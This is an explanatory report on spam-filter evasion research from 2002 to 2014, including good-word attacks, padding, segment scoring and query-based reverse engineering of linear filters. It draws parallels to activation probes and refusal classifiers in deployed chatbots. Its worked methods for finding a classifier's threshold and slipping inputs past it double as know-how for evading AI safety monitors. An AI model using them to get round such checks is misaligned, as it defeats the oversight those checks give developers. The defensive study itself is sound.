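# What the Spam Filtering Arms Race Predicts for Refusal Triggers That Read a Model's Internal State

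## Spam filters, refusals and detectors that read a model's activations

A spam filter sends each incoming email to either the inbox or a junk folder. Most filters are trained on past mail that people have labeled as spam or legitimate, and they learn which words and other traits separate the two. Some AI systems now include a similar component. Chatbots such as Claude and Gemini run on a language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time, and a small classifier can score each exchange for signs of harm while the model works. The classifier is a learned refusal trigger if a high score makes the system refuse, stop partway through its answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Some of these triggers take the text of the exchange as input, while others take the numbers that the language model computes internally as it processes that text.

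A spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones arrive. Someone who wants harmful help from an AI system can similarly send it requests and see which ones it refuses. What does this imply for a detector inside a language model? Most of the terms needed to answer this question apply to both mail filters and AI systems.

### Features, weights and thresholds

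A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, which here are "block" and "allow". It works on features, meaning properties of the input written as numbers, such as how many times a certain word occurs. The simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant offset. Training sets w and b. The filter blocks any input whose score s is above a chosen threshold.

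A simple filter might count mentions of "prize" in a message, runs of exclamation marks in the subject line, and mentions of "meeting", with weights of 2, 1 and −1.5 respectively, an offset of −1 and a threshold of 0. The negative weight makes "meeting" count as evidence that a message is legitimate. A message with two mentions of "prize", one run of exclamation marks and no "meeting" scores 4 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 4, and the filter blocks it. A colleague's note about an office raffle, with one "prize", two mentions of "meeting" and no exclamation marks in the subject line, scores 2 + 0 − 3 − 1 = −2 and gets through.

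Real filters have many more features, but the arithmetic can be just as simple. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up the scores of all the rules that a message matches. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the default threshold of 5.0 is "quite aggressive" and suits a single user, while an internet provider should probably choose 8.0 or 10.0. The right scores also vary by organization. A medical practice has to lower the scores for drug-related words, and a mortgage broker has to do the same for words about debt.

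Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, the spam message's 4 becomes 0.98 and the raffle note's −2 becomes 0.12. The order of the messages stays the same, so a threshold on the probability can flag the same messages as a threshold on the raw score.

### False positives and false negatives

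A filter can block a harmless message or request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Raising the threshold for blocking reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. Suppose that five spam messages receive spam probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.80, 0.51 and 0.30, and five legitimate ones receive 0.75, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02.

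| Threshold | Legitimate messages blocked (of 5) | Spam messages let through (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold classifies all ten messages correctly, because one legitimate message scores higher than two of the spam messages. Only a better classifier, one that separates the two groups' scores further, could reduce both kinds of error at once. Without one, the operator has to decide which error is worse. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine-learning course, therefore warns against choosing 0.5 automatically. An operator who thinks losing a legitimate email is worse than letting spam into the inbox should set the threshold higher.

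A spam filter's false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of spam it misses. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* gives the example of a test on 1,500 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. The filter blocks 2 of the legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 0.13%, and misses 30 of the spam messages, a false negative rate of 3%. Even with a low false positive rate, most blocked inputs can be harmless if harmful ones are rare. For example, if one in every 10,000 requests to an AI system is harmful, a detector that catches all the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would block 100 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones out of a million.

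### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer handles a request in these steps.

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.
2. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token. This list, the embedding, is the token's starting vector.
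3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a second operation, the feedforward step, transforms each vector separately. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, show how the model adds the output of both operations to the token's vector, so that the vector becomes a running sum of what the layers have contributed.
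4. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at every layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four open models, in which each list has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. Few of these numbers have a meaning that a person could name, unlike a spam filter's measure of how often the word "prize" occurs.

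Activations depend on context. One of Tsatsos's pairs of test questions asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and how to kill a person. A model that reads from left to right computes identical activations at "kill" in both questions because the text up to that point is the same. The activations diverge once the wording differs, and the last token's vector can carry information about the whole question.

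An internal-state detector is a classifier that takes activations, and not only text, as its input. The smallest kind is the probe. Its builder picks a layer, takes the activation vector h that the model computes there, and applies the formula from the spam example:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The output p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, this probe has 4,096 weights and one offset. To train it, developers run exchanges labelled harmful or harmless through the language model and record the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p is high for the harmful exchanges and low for the harmless ones.

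The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) use activations from one layer near the middle of the model, and some replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also describes joining the activations of several layers into one longer vector. Since a conversation has many tokens, a probe needs a rule for combining the tokens' scores, such as taking the average or the maximum.

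The vector w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Tsatsos points out that shifting h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained the same kind of classifier on weighted word counts instead of activations. The probe therefore differs from a word-counting spam filter in where its features come from. A spammer writes the words that the filter counts, while a chatbot user can change h only through what the language model computes from the user's words.

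### Refusals from the model and refusals from a detector

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way generates its refusal as ordinary text, without a separate score or threshold. A learned refusal trigger operates outside that process and can block a request that the model would have answered.

A refusal written by the model and an intervention by a classifier can look alike to someone using a chatbot, but programmers who use Claude through its API can tell them apart. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's own refusals arrive as standard text responses, while a classifier's intervention ends the response with a special "refusal" marker. The classifier can act before the model has produced anything or partway through an answer. A programmer can also arrange for another model to take over. According to Anthropic's *Refusals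 and fallback*, a flagged request may go to a less capable model or get no answer, depending on the subject. Programmers can't tell from the response whether the classifier read the text or the activations.

An external classifier is a separate model that reads the text of an exchange and scores it. It may itself be a language model instructed to judge whether a request is harmful. Kramár and colleagues note that if the judge is about as capable as the model it monitors, checking every exchange could double the cost of running the system. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that a probe costs far less because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed.

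Developers can combine the two in a cascade, in which a detector that needs little computation screens everything and sends only suspicious cases to one that needs more. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the system allows an exchange if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold and blocks it if the score is at or above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. In the version by Cunningham and colleagues, the first detector can only escalate an exchange, not refuse it. Its false positives use extra computation but do not turn users away, so its threshold can be low. Google has put probes into Gemini, and Anthropic has designed a system for production use that combines probes with external classifiers.

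### What an attacker may know

How hard a detector is to evade depends partly on what the attacker knows about it. Even knowing only the published method is of some use. Papers on probes disclose the formula and much of the training procedure, but not the weights of any deployed detector. Evasion research has long considered attackers who build a substitute for the detector they want to evade. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes how an attacker can train a substitute classifier, prepare inputs against it and check whether they also work on the real one.

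An attacker with access to the system can also send test queries, which are inputs meant only to reveal whether the filter blocks them. In most cases the reply shows only whether the input was blocked. A refusal from Anthropic's interface usually also names a policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, but it gives no score.

Some services return a score as well as a verdict. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents an external classifier that developers can use to filter content. It returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm; a frame from a war film, for instance, received 0.86 for violence. In the three-feature spam filter, if the sender of the message that scored 4 removes the exclamation marks, the score drops to 3. A sender who sees the scores learns that the change helped and by how much, while one who sees only "blocked" both times learns that the change was not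 enough, but not whether it had any effect. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call attacks that use the scores "score-based" and those that use only the verdict "decision-based".

The most knowledgeable attacker has the full weights. SpamAssassin's users are in this position because the software comes with a file of the standard rule scores, although a site may have changed its own copy. Such an attacker can calculate a message's score without sending test queries that the operator might notice. To do the same for a probe, the attacker would need w and b, and also at least the language model's layers up to the one the probe reads, to compute h.

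Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing else, and gray-box when the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Testers study white-box attackers, who may be rare in practice, to learn how a defence holds up in the worst case. An adaptive attacker changes tactics in response to the particular defence in use. Knowledge and adaptation are separate, since a spammer who sees only which messages arrive can still adapt.

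### Evasion and poisoning

The attackers described so far all face a filter that has finished training. They practise evasion, which means altering the input until the filter wrongly lets it through, so each success is a deliberate false negative. The altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) expresses this as a limit on how far the attacker may move from the original message, and gives the example of a spammer who can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning. A person seeking harmful help from a language model has a similar constraint, because the reworded request must still get a useful answer.

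Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker inserts or alters examples in the filter's training data so that training produces a worse filter. This changes w and b in the formula, whereas evasion changes only x. Poisoning can also affect more than the attacker's own messages, because the filter may then misjudge mail from any sender, including legitimate mail that it would once have delivered.

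To poison a filter or detector, an attacker must be able to influence its training data. Spammers can do this when a filter keeps learning from the mail its users receive, because that mail includes spam. An attacker can do it through requests to a language model only if the developer later uses those requests to train the detector.

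## 2002 to 2005: Word-scoring filters and the addition of innocent words

The first spam filters used handwritten rules. A programmer would notice that many spam messages began with "Dear Friend" or had a subject line in capitals, and add a line of code to block such mail. In his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that a filter should instead learn the signs of spam from examples.

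Graham had spent about six months writing rules. Simple ones worked well at first. A search for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and also flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of the spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules produced more false positives. Graham then tried a program that counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and calculated how strongly each word pointed to spam. Some of the best indicators were words a rule-writer was unlikely to think of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

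The new filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) reports that an improved version caught about 99.75% of spam over one month. It had also blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, though Graham thought the sample was too small to trust that figure. Both results come from one person's mail, and the filter had learned from that person's past mail.

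Two research groups had presented filters similar to Graham's in 1998, before his own, but the better of the two caught only 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. It was trained on only 160 spam messages and 466 legitimate ones, and it ignored the message headers, the lines that record an email's sender and route. Graham said in an interview with USENIX, an association for computing professionals, that the news in 2002 was that this kind of filtering could be made to work.

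### From word counts to a sum

The calculation starts from how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In an example from Graham, "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages (20%) and 3 of 500 legitimate ones (0.6%), so it is about 33 times as common in spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally frequent, and we know only that a message contains "cash", the probability that it is spam is 0.971.

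To combine several words, the filter uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. For a message with words 1 to n, the rule gives the odds of spam as

P(spam | words) / P(legit | words) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × [P(words | spam) / P(words | legit)]

The last bracket is a problem, because almost every message is a new combination of words and the filter has no count for it. A naive Bayes filter gets around this by assuming that, within each kind of mail, words occur independently of one another. The assumption is false, since "mortgage" makes "rate" more likely, but it lets the filter replace the last bracket with a product of one ratio per word. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

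score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legit)]

This is the weighted sum from the three-feature filter. Each word's weight is the logarithm of its ratio, called its log-odds, and the offset b is the logarithm of the overall ratio of spam to legitimate mail. With natural logarithms, "cash" has a weight of +3.5. A word equally common in both kinds of mail has a weight of 0, and one more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight.

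Suppose "cheap" has a weight of +1.0 and "mortgage" +1.5, the offset is 0, and the filter blocks any message scoring above 1.0. An advertisement with both words scores 2.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "agenda" and "attached", each with a weight of −1.0. The score falls to 0.5 and the message gets through, although the recipient can still read the offer of a cheap mortgage.

The attack works because the score is additive. Each word contributes the same amount regardless of its position or context, so unrelated innocent text can offset the words of the advertisement. In *spam classification breaker*, a post to a programmers' mailing list, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed the weakness to the naive assumption, which makes filters accept an innocent word "no matter where it appears".

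An extreme case involved POPFile, a free filter by John Graham-Cumming that counted every repetition of a word separately. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a pharmacy advertisement that the filter had correctly blocked and added the word "one" 1,000 times. In this user's mail, "one" was very slightly more typical of legitimate messages than of spam, so its weight was about −0.14. The repetitions subtracted about 143 from the message's original score of about +8.7, which lowered POPFile's estimated probability of spam to about 6 in 10⁵⁹. Capping the number of times a word counts in one message would have stopped this attack, but not an attack that used many different words.

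Graham's filter was partly protected against added words because it scored only the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from neutral. A long passage of bland text made no difference, but strongly innocent words could lower the score. In one of Graham's own examples, an unusual spam message had a spam probability of 0.9027, just above the threshold of 0.9. In log-odds, its score was 2.23 and the threshold was 2.20. One more word as innocent as "sorry" (−2.4) would have displaced "valuable" (+1.5), the weakest of the fifteen, and lowered the score to about −1.7.

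Graham knew of the danger but thought it was small. A spammer would need words that were unusually common in one recipient's legitimate mail, such as the names of friends or the terms of a profession, and these differ from person to person. Graham's own mail was full of the word "Lisp", a programming language, which worked as a kind of password. One spam message got past his filter because it happened to mention Perl, Python and someone called Morris, which was also the name of a friend of his, but it probably would not have got past anyone else's filter.

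### The tests of 2004

Graham-Cumming tested the idea on POPFile and presented the results at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. In the first test, he added random words to a short spam message. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), a review of the published evidence, reports that only 0.04% of the altered messages got through the filter.

In the second test, Graham-Cumming sent one account 10,000 copies of a message, each with different random words and a "web bug", a remote image that reports back to the sender when someone opens the message. A second filter learned from these reports which words the delivered copies had in common. This produced a short list of words, a single one of which could be enough to get spam through. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which quotes a BBC report on the test, gives "Berkshire", "Marriott", "wireless",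 "touch" and "comment" as examples.

Sending ten thousand messages to learn one person's vocabulary isn't worth it for a spammer, who gets no feedback anyway if the recipient's mail program doesn't load remote images. Graham-Cumming also tried the easier method of collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on public web pages, and found that the filter treated about 40% of them as purely innocent. Graham was right that the innocent words differ for each recipient, but too confident that spammers couldn't find them.

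In the same year, Wittel and Wu tested two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They started with one short advertisement for a spyware remover and made 1,000 variants of it for each number of added words, from 10 to 400. Some variants had random dictionary words and others had words from a list of common English words. SpamBayes can label a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. With 100 dictionary words added, it labeled none of the variants legitimate and 978 unsure. With 100 common words, it labeled 943 legitimate. Adding the original advertisement to the training data reduced that to 735, but 200 common words still got every variant through.

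CRM114, which scores sequences of words as well as single words, labeled all the variants as spam. Adding common words even tended to raise its spam scores. Wittel and Wu suggested that some of the random combinations formed sequences that CRM114 had learned to associate with spam.

These small tests used only one advertisement, and critics pointed out that the test messages had very few headers, which most filters of this type rely on heavily. When a message contains little evidence of spam, padding can also outweigh that evidence more easily. The tests did show that the same padding could defeat one statistical filter but not another.

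### Lowd and Meek's good-word study

In 2005, Lowd and Meek published the first careful measurements of how many innocent words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. The filters used just under 290,000 features.

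One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression. Both add up word weights and compare the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's counts alone, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until the total best predicts the labels. The simple probe described earlier is also a logistic regression.

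Lowd and Meek set both filters' thresholds so that each blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That is far more than any real provider would accept, though part of it reflects users' labeling mistakes. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through. If each word has a weight of −0.01, the spammer needs 100 of them.

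In the passive attacks the spammer has no feedback and has to guess which words are innocent. Lowd and Meek tried three ways of guessing:

- random words from a dictionary
- the most frequent words in news articles, written English, spoken English or messages on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups
- words that were much more frequent in one of these four collections than in a public archive of recent spam

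In the active attacks, the spammer sends test queries to the filter. The spammer first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary word at a time to see which words get it through. A quick version of the attack stops once it has found enough words that work, while a thorough version keeps comparing words to find the strongest.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test queries |
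|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes the score worse | Makes the score worse | None |
| Most frequent English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | None |
| Much more frequent in English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 | None |
| Active, quick version | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Active, thorough version | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The ranges in the table reflect the choice of word collection. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, so a spammer who didn't know which filter was in use could easily pick the wrong source. Test queries removed that uncertainty and sharply reduced the number of words a spammer had to add. Tens of thousands of queries are worth sending only if the filter protects enough mailboxes. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even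 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter, which used logistic regression, was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to defeat by active attack. It gave a few words very large weights. The most innocent word had a weight of −0.63, almost two-thirds of what the median spam message needed to pass as legitimate, while the largest negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes, and they expected that an even stronger penalty would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

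### Why random and common words did little

Graham-Cumming failed with random words and Lowd and Meek succeeded with chosen ones because an added word helps spam pass a filter more the more common it is in legitimate mail than in spam. A random dictionary word is rare in both. By 2004 spammers were padding their messages with such words, and most email was spam, so if a rare word appeared in a filter's training mail at all, it had probably appeared in spam. Graham-Cumming gave this explanation, and Lowd and Meek's results confirmed it a year later.

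Very common words have a different defect. They are frequent in both legitimate mail and spam, so the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. Against the maximum entropy filter, the best list of common words had an average weight of about −0.001. The nine words from the thorough active attack averaged about −0.11, nearly a hundred times as much. A spammer can compensate for weak words by adding more of them, as Wittel and Wu did with SpamBayes, but a thousand extra words make the advertisement very long.

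Lowd and Meek's filters each served all users, so one list of words would get spam into everybody's mailbox. Graham had recommended a separate filter for each person, trained on that person's own mail, which would force the spammer to start again with every recipient. Wittel and Wu likewise noted that an organization is easier to attack if it uses a single filter for everyone. A company that runs the same refusal trigger for all users of its chatbot is in the same position as Hotmail.

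### Retraining on attacked mail

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only one that worked. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the internet. It could also give some wrong answers on purpose to confuse a spammer who sends test queries, but the spammer can repeat each query, and the filter would make more mistakes on everyone's mail.

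Retraining the filter on messages that contained the added words worked as a defence. Lowd and Meek padded each spam message with words from the active attacks until it got through, or gave up after 100 words. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the quick version and 87% less when they came from the thorough one. The maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less in both cases. They then padded the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, labelled it as spam and added the whole set to the training data, with duplicates to give it more influence. Both filters recovered almost completely. Against padded spam, they blocked at worst 0.15% less than before any attack. On ordinary spam, they did slightly better than the original filters.

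Retraining therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy in this experiment, but it required thousands of newly labeled messages. It also had to happen faster than spammers could find new words, and Lowd and Meek said they could only "assume (and hope!)" that it would.

Later work was less optimistic about retraining. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam*, also found that it helped. A logistic regression filter caught far more of the padded test messages after they added just 10 innocent words to half of the training spam. But they stressed that this works only if later attacks use the same words as the training examples. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, argued that a single round of retraining offers little protection because spammers adapt quickly and labels are expensive.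 They proposed repeatedly simulating an attack on the current filter, adding the successful messages to the training data, and retraining. Retraining on incoming mail also exposes a filter to poisoning.

### Scoring segments separately

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a filter that would resist padding it had never seen. They split each message into segments, scored each segment separately and treated the message as spam if any one segment was spam. If pⱼ is the probability that segment j is spam, the probability for a message with k segments is

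P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

In the mortgage example, the segment with "cheap" and "mortgage" scores 2.5, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 0.92. The segment with "agenda" and "attached" scores −2.0, or 0.12. Together they give 1 − 0.08 × 0.88 = 0.93, above the 0.73 that corresponds to the threshold of 1.0. Adding an innocent segment can't lower the result, because it multiplies the product being subtracted from 1 by a number below 1, which can't make that product larger.

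The filter's success depends heavily on how it divides the message. The simplest of the four methods that Jorgensen and colleagues tried cut the message in half, assuming that spammers put their padding at the beginning or the end. The most successful method ignored position and sorted the words into three groups (typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, and neutral) according to their frequencies in the training data.

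They tested these filters on 36,674 messages in order of arrival, training on one batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 innocent words to half of the spam in each test batch. They set the thresholds so that 90% of the messages labeled as spam really were spam.

| Filter | Spam caught, no words added | Spam caught, 500 words added to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, one score | 98.4% | 50.0% |
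| Logistic regression, one score | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Segments: two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Segments: three word groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Half of the spam had no padding, so a figure close to 50% means that nearly all the padded messages got through. Padding barely affected the filter with three word groups. However, that filter misses 3.7% of ordinary spam (first column), compared with 1.4% for logistic regression with a single score, so an operator who adopted it would let through more than twice as much spam when nobody was attacking.

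Discounting innocent words makes a filter less accurate because those words are real evidence that an email is legitimate. In the three-feature filter, the colleague's note about an office raffle got through because two mentions of "meeting" outweighed one "prize". If that filter scored "prize" in a segment of its own, with the same weights, the segment would score 2 − 1 = 1, above the threshold of 0, and the filter would block the note. Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effect by training a logistic regression filter on spam-like words only. Padding had no effect on this filter, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam. Graham had noted in 2002 that a legitimate email containing the word "sex" gets through because its other words are evidence that it is legitimate.

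Spreading the innocent words through the message, so that both halves contained plenty of them, reduced the share of spam caught by the two-halves filter from 67.3% to 50.6% but did not affect the filter that sorted words into groups. In a harsher test, the spammer knew the training data and the selected features, and added every useful innocent word to every spam message. The filter with three word groups then caught 74.3% of the spam, compared with 5.7% for logistic regression. However, more than a fifth of the mail that the three-group filter blocked was legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

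A probe's designer faces a similar choice when combining token scores across a conversation. Averaging lets harmless tokens offset harmful ones, as a single total does in a mail filter. Taking the maximum is closer to the rule that one bad segment is enough to flag a message.

### Treating interchangeable words as one

Spammers can also lower a score by replacing guilty words. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) examined attackers who swap a word for a synonym, such as "money" for "cash", or change a few letters, as in "claerance" for "clearance". Earlier models of evasion assumed that every changed word made the message less useful to the spammer, even if the replacement was equivalent. Such substitutions barely reduce the message's usefulness, because the recipient still understands it, so the earlier models overstated how safe filters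 were.

Li and Vorobeychik's simplest remedy was to group interchangeable words into classes and use each class as one feature. The feature is present if any word in the class occurs in the message, so swapping one for another does not change the score. They tested this filter, an ordinary classifier and two methods designed for adversarial settings against a simulated spammer with a limited number of test queries. On email from the energy company Enron, the grouped features often did better than the two specialised methods. The grouped features did relatively poorly on a second collection, Ling-spam, although even the ordinary classifier made few errors there.

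They showed these results as error curves and gave no single figure for how much accuracy grouping loses when nobody is attacking. Graham's filter suggests where such a loss would come from. In 2003 Graham did the opposite and split words into finer categories, which raised the number of distinct features from about 23,000 to about 187,000. The spam probability was 0.65 for "free" in the body of a message but 0.9999 for "FREE" in the subject line. Deliberate misspellings were also stronger evidence of spam than the correctly spelled words. A filter that treats all the variants as one feature loses these distinctions, and it loses most where the disguise itself is evidence of spam.

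Grouping also protects only against substitutions the designer has foreseen. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked whether changes of one or two letters fairly represented more sophisticated substitutions. Li and Vorobeychik replied that they had also tried three and four letters, and that they meant the experiment to illustrate a general point, not to analyse every kind of substitution. Their second remedy, which chose the filter's weights by anticipating how a simulated spammer would respond, had lower error than the alternatives on all three data sets, but it depended on a model of the spammer's costs and number of test queries.

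## 2005 to 2014: How many test messages it takes to find a filter's boundary

In Lowd and Meek's good-word study, test queries helped the spammer find strong innocent words. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, posed as mathematical questions how few queries a spammer needs and how close the altered message can stay to the original. They considered it unrealistic to assume, as earlier research had, that the attacker knows the filter perfectly.

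### The reverse engineering problem

Lowd and Meek called their problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. The spammer can then test any other message to learn whether the filter blocks it, but never sees a score. The spammer is trying to find an allowed message that differs as little as possible from the advertisement they would most like to send.

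A cost function measures that difference. Lowd and Meek mostly studied linear costs:

cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − x₁\*| + c₂|x₂ − x₂\*| + … + cₙ|xₙ − xₙ\*|

Here x\* is the ideal advertisement, x is the altered version, and cᵢ is the weight given to changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would have a high weight because the message sells less without it. If every cᵢ is 1, the cost is uniform, and for a filter that only records which words are present, it equals the number of words added or removed.

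The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter allows. Finding a message with exactly that cost can be too hard, so Lowd and Meek also accepted messages within a factor k of it. If the smallest change that evades the filter is 10 words, a factor of 2 permits changing up to 20.

They counted a family of filters as vulnerable if some method always gets within the factor using polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the data describing the filter and the two starting messages. With n = 100 features, a method that needs n² queries sends 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ sends about 10³⁰.

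Some filters are not vulnerable in this sense. Lowd and Meek described a filter that allows only two of all possible messages. A spammer who starts with the one he would less like to send can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations. Nobody could use such a filter for mail, but it shows that any guarantee that an attacker will succeed with few test messages has to depend on the filter's form.

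### Linear filters with continuous features

Lowd and Meek's strongest result is for linear filters, which compare a weighted sum of a message's features with a threshold, when those features can take any numerical value. For any linear cost function and any ε above 0, a spammer can use polynomially many queries to find a message that passes the filter at no more than 1 + ε times the minimum cost.

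The three-feature filter from the start of this report can serve as an example if we assume that a message can contain a fraction of a word. Its weights are 2 for "prize", 1 for a run of exclamation marks and −1.5 for "meeting", with an offset of −1 and a threshold of 0. The filter blocks the spam message, which has two mentions of "prize", one run of exclamation marks and no "meeting". It allows the raffle note, which has one "prize", no exclamation marks and two mentions of "meeting". The spammer knows these two verdicts but not the weights.

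1. The spammer turns the spam into the raffle note one feature at a time. With one "prize" fewer the filter still blocks it, and the same is true once the exclamation marks are gone. Adding two mentions of "meeting" gets it through, so "meeting" must have a negative weight.
2. The spammer varies the amount of "meeting" in this last message, halving the interval each time, until the verdict flips at about 0.67. Ten queries shrink an interval of 2 to about 0.002.
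3. The spammer adds one more "meeting" to the borderline message and then increases another feature until the filter blocks it again. This takes 0.75 of a "prize" or 1.5 runs of exclamation marks. "Prize" therefore weighs 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as much as "meeting", and a run of exclamation marks 1/1.5 = 0.67 times as much. These match the true ratios, 2/1.5 and 1/1.5.
4. The spammer divides each relative weight by the price of changing that feature, returns to the original spam and changes only the feature with the highest result.

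If removing a "prize" costs 5 and the other two changes cost 1 per unit, the results are 0.27 for "prize", 0.67 for exclamation marks and 1 for "meeting". The original message scores 4, so the spammer needs 4/1.5 = 2.67 mentions of "meeting", at a cost of 2.67, or three mentions in a real email.

Changing a single feature is enough because the score is a sum. Per unit of cost, changing "meeting" lowers the score by 1.5, changing exclamation marks lowers it by 1, and changing "prize" lowers it by 0.4, so any mixture would lower it by less than 1.5. The factor is 1 + ε rather than exactly 1 because the halving searches only approximate the weights, but each extra query halves the remaining error.

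### Filters that record only whether a word is present

Lowd and Meek's spam filters had yes-or-no features, such as whether a message contains a given word. A spammer therefore can't add 2.67 of the best word and has to find a good combination of words instead. Lowd and Meek proved that if all changes count equally, the spammer can find a combination that takes at most twice the minimum number of changes.

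The spammer starts from an allowed message and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal advertisement. The spammer then undoes any one change, or replaces any two with one new change, if the message still gets through. The search ends when neither step works any more.

The mortgage filter from the previous section blocks any message scoring above 1.0, and the advertisement with "cheap" and "mortgage" scores 2.5. Suppose the spammer keeps those two words and adds five from an ordinary office email: "minutes" (−0.6), "Thursday" (−0.4), "regards" (−0.4), "office" (−0.3) and "lunch" (−0.1). The score falls to 0.7 and the message gets through. It still gets through without "lunch", at 0.8, but removing any of the other four as well gets it blocked. The spammer then replaces "regards" and "office" with "agenda" (−1.0), which lowers the score to 0.5. "Thursday" is now unnecessary too, and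 removing it leaves "minutes" and "agenda" and a score of 0.9. Two added words is the minimum, because no single word in this filter scores −1.5 or lower.

The search can also stop with more words than necessary. A spammer could end up with three words worth −0.55 each when two words worth −0.8 each would have been enough. Swapping two of the three for one of the −0.8 words leaves a score of 1.15, which is too high, and the spammer never tries replacing all three at once.

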